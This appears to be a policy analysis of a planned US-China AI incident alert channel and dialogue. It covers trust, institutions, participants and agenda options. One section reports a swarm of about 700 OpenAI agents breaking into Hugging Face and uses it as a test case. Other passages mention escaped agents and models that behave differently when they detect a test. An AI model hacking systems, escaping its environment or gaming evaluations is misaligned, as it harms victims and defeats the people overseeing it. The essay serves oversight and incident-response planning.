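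Frontier AI companies know more about their models than either government does, but they have no clear place in the talks. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* calls private-sector involvement a key element missing from the alert system. Kimmel suggests inviting public comments, as Washington did for its planned Board of Trade with China. Officials could, for example, ask companies which warning signs they see in the latest open-weight models. Godek and Elmgren would go further by giving industry representatives their own group within the dialogue.

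Governments have good reasons to keep companies at some distance from the talks. Companies compete with each other, they would lobby, and three American agencies have accused the leading Chinese companies of theft. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, expects companies on both sides to keep pressing for an advantage. It may be enough for each company to brief its own government beforehand and keep an engineer available by telephone.

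### Is mistrust the real obstacle?

Most of these problems may be secondary to a lack of trust. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told The Straits Times that the substance would come only once the United States and China trusted each other. Past crises support his view. Elmgren and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, recall that calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after a collision between military aircraft in 2001. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the Chinese military did not connect the American defense secretary's call to his counterpart on a crisis line. The Americans knew whom to call in each case, so better matching would not have helped.

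The Geneva talks of 2024 also fit this view better than Asia Society's view that missing institutions are to blame. The talks lapsed even though they included CAC, which has authority over Chinese developers, and, Sheehan believes, the US Commerce Department.

Kimmel's survey supports this. Seven former American officials who had joined talks with China, and six people from unofficial AI dialogues or AI safety work, rated twelve possible topics for their value and chance of progress. The former officials gave better than even odds of progress to only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The AI safety participants were more hopeful about nearly every topic. The exact ratings mean little, because there were only thirteen participants, all Kimmel's contacts or their referrals, but people who had watched politics end earlier talks clearly expected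 it to happen again.

Mistrust is only part of the explanation. Biden and Xi agreed on human control of nuclear weapons in 2024, when relations were poor. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that an alert system does not require strategic trust, only an acknowledgement that both countries are vulnerable. Godek and Elmgren point to the US and Chinese militaries' regular consultations on safety at sea as a sign that a dialogue can last if it has fixed meetings, a narrow scope and some value for both sides. China cancelled a round in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, but the consultations later resumed.

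The two explanations probably apply to different tasks. Mistrust limits what governments will share and can stop them from contacting each other during a crisis. But when both sides want to compare test methods and fail, the more likely cause is a lack of staff, mandates or shared terms.

Kimmel also raises the less flattering possibility that each government wants to look responsible by talking while avoiding any real change. Neither trust nor better institutions would help with that. One way to tell is to watch how quickly governments take the easy steps. Naming the people who answer the incident channel takes almost no effort and reveals no secrets, so a long delay would suggest a lack of interest.

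### If OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese company

In an attack from 11 to 13 July 2026, a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source AI. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. Suppose the victim had been a similar platform in Shanghai.

The Chinese company would have been the first to know, and might have reported the intrusion to CNCERT, the cybersecurity centre under CAC, within a day or two. OpenAI did not make the connection until a week after the attack had ended. Nobody in the United States could have warned China during that week, because nobody knew the agents were American. Chinese investigators would have seen a large, coordinated attack, perhaps from rented American servers, and some would surely have suspected the National Security Agency (NSA).

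Bessent has described the incident channel as a way for each side to warn the other about its own models. A channel that carries only such warnings would miss incidents in which the side responsible does not know its model is involved. In this case, a question from Beijing would have been more useful than a warning from Washington. If Chinese officials had asked on 14 July whether an American system was responsible, CAISI could have asked the five developers it works with to check their records, and OpenAI might have found the answer several days earlier.

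OpenAI would have known from 20 July, and the decision to warn China would have begun with the company. No general law required it to tell the US government, and its lawyers might have advised it to wait. It could have gone to CAISI, but the agency's head, Chris Fall, also resigned on 20 July, as reported in TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026). CAISI could have explained the incident to the rest of the government but could not have decided what to tell China.

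The offices with a say would have disagreed. The NSA might have opposed a detailed warning because it would tell China what American agents could do. Diplomats would have wanted to speak before Beijing accused Washington in public. Somebody close to the president would have had to choose between them, but Jay Clayton did not start his coordinating role until October.

There was also no obvious way to send the message. Bessent could have called He Lifeng, although their AI talks had not begun. The American and Chinese militaries have a crisis line, but Elmgren and Koh say that using it requires 48 hours' notice, and a call from the Pentagon would have made the affair look military. An email from CAISI to a Chinese laboratory would have been quick, but the laboratory couldn't have known whether CAISI spoke for the American government.

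In Beijing, He Lifeng would have had to pass the warning to CAC, which he does not control. The engineers repairing the platform would have wanted server addresses, a list of stolen passwords and an assurance that no agents were still running. Their political superiors would mainly have wanted to know whether the attack was deliberate. Testers and diplomats might have had to write the message together for it to be useful to the engineers and also calm the politicians.

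The case also exposes a weakness in Elmgren and Koh's definition of an AI incident as an event that endangers life or property and calls for "an urgent large-scale response". By 20 July the attack had been over for a week, so an American official could have concluded that it no longer counted. But a late explanation could still have helped the victim clean up and prevented retaliation against the wrong culprit. Elmgren and Koh would also leave clearly hostile acts by states to other channels. If Beijing had already blamed the NSA, it might have refused to discuss the attack in the one channel that could have corrected the mistake.

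Warnings can be slow even between allies. OpenAI learned in August 2026 of a breach involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, at least ten days and possibly nearly six weeks later. Mistrust between Washington and Canberra probably did not cause the delay, since the two governments routinely share intelligence. A hotline between them would have shortened it only if Washington had learned of the breach first.

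Some of the missing pieces now exist, at least on paper. CAISI has asked companies to report escaped agents, Clayton's task force is working on reporting standards, and Washington and Beijing have agreed to set up the channel. But reporting in the United States is still voluntary. Elmgren and Koh accept that neither country has good domestic reporting yet, but they argue against waiting for it because a channel takes time to build and costs little. Their argument is sound, though a government that hears nothing through a new channel may wrongly conclude that nothing has happened.

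China could have even more trouble identifying an agent that runs on a Chinese model. CAC can demand records from a Chinese company, but many Chinese models are free to download. If someone in a third country ran a copy of one and its agents attacked an American bank, the developer might have no records to hand over, and Beijing could honestly say it did not know.

### Which arrangements might work?

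The smallest change would keep Bessent and He in charge and leave the detailed work to standing groups. Sheehan has suggested that CAC could lead a group on testing. Godek and Elmgren propose a coordinating body with groups for technical officials, industry and cybersecurity, with the cybersecurity group covering both military and civilian matters. Bessent and He would have to let specialists meet without them. The main danger is that they also handle tariffs and chips, so a trade dispute could lead either side to cancel a meeting on escaped AI agents. Setting separate, fixed dates for the specialists' meetings would protect those meetings a little.

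For the incident channel, Elmgren and Koh propose a closer match by function, in which the State Department would deal with China's foreign ministry while CAISI and CAC supplied the technical knowledge. Their model is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, a State Department office that exchanges notifications with other governments under arms-control agreements. Its director comes from the State Department and its deputy director from the armed forces. In an AI version, the deputy could come from CAISI. An office with both a diplomat and a tester could have made the warning about the Shanghai platform useful to both engineers and politicians.

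The nuclear comparison is limited because a government knows where its missiles are but learns about an escaped agent from a company, if at all. CAISI would also have to spare some of its few staff, and the Treasury, which now leads the dialogue, would have to let the State Department run part of it. On the Chinese side, Elmgren and Koh would want CAC to take part as a state body, not in its party role. They also recommend regular exchanges outside emergencies, because a line is less likely to work in a crisis if nobody has been using it.

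Starting with a narrow agenda would make any of these designs easier, but people disagree about what should be on it. When Kimmel combined the ratings for value and chance of progress, the top four topics were AI help with weapons of mass destruction, biosecurity controls on models, misuse by criminals or terrorists, and nuclear risk. Zhao would begin with incident warnings, uncontrollable agents and misuse by non-state groups.

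Biological misuse suits an exchange of methods, since neither government wants AI to help a terrorist make a biological weapon. The testers would have to discuss safeguards and how to measure them without revealing their most dangerous test questions. Cyber incidents suit the alert channel because they have already happened and will happen again. But both countries also hack routinely, and a promise to restrain hacking would run into the problem that undid a 2015 agreement on commercial cyber-theft. That agreement depended on the intent behind a hack, and neither side trusted the other to judge it. Fixing flaws in open-source software might avoid this problem, since a repair protects everyone who uses the program, though intelligence agencies may prefer to keep some flaws secret.

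Several experts suggest a still less ambitious arrangement, in which counterparts exchange methods without any access to models. At a Brookings Institution event in October, Sheehan proposed discussing how to test systems that behave differently when they recognise a test, and how to build test environments that agents cannot escape. In the same discussion, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a framework for now. He said the data for it did not exist and preferred standards, principles and guidelines.

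An exchange of methods could begin with a model that anyone can download, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2. CAISI and Shanghai AI Laboratory could test it on the same public questions, as the American, British and Singaporean institutes did with Meta's Llama in 2024, and work out why their scores differed. Both already use the British toolkit Inspect, and nobody would have to hand over a model or a secret. However, the two sides might stay with easy questions for years because these offend nobody, and learn little about dangerous capabilities.

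CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* proposes a promise that also requires no sharing of model weights or secrets. Before using any AI system to help with nuclear, military or crisis decisions, each country would test it for a tendency to escalate or a bias against particular countries. The promise would be hard to verify because each side would test its own systems and the other would have to take its word for the results.

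Unofficial experts can do some of this preparation. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe travelling to China as private researchers about two weeks before the May summit, where they made the American case about loss of control. Kimmel cites a count of twelve unofficial AI dialogues between China and the West. Such talks affect policy only if an official with the authority to use the results reads them. Kyle Chan of Brookings said at the October event that an official dialogue matters on the Chinese side because it gives a "green light from the top".

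Experts who already worry about AI may also agree with each other too easily, as the gap between the two halves of Kimmel's panel suggests. Former negotiators could tell them early which ideas the governments would reject. One sign of influence would be the inclusion of Zeng Yi, the Beijing safety researcher, in the Chinese team, which Asia Society planned to treat as a clue to how Beijing would approach the dialogue.

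A third country could host the talks, as Switzerland did in 2024. Neutral ground makes a meeting easier to arrange when neither side wants to be seen travelling to the other. But the Geneva talks did not continue, and Trump and Xi now meet often enough that finding a venue is hardly the problem. A host with its own testers, such as Britain or Singapore, could do more by repeating a disputed test on an open-weight model. To test an unreleased American model, it would need consent from the developer and probably the White House, and that consent can be lost quickly, as Britain found in September.
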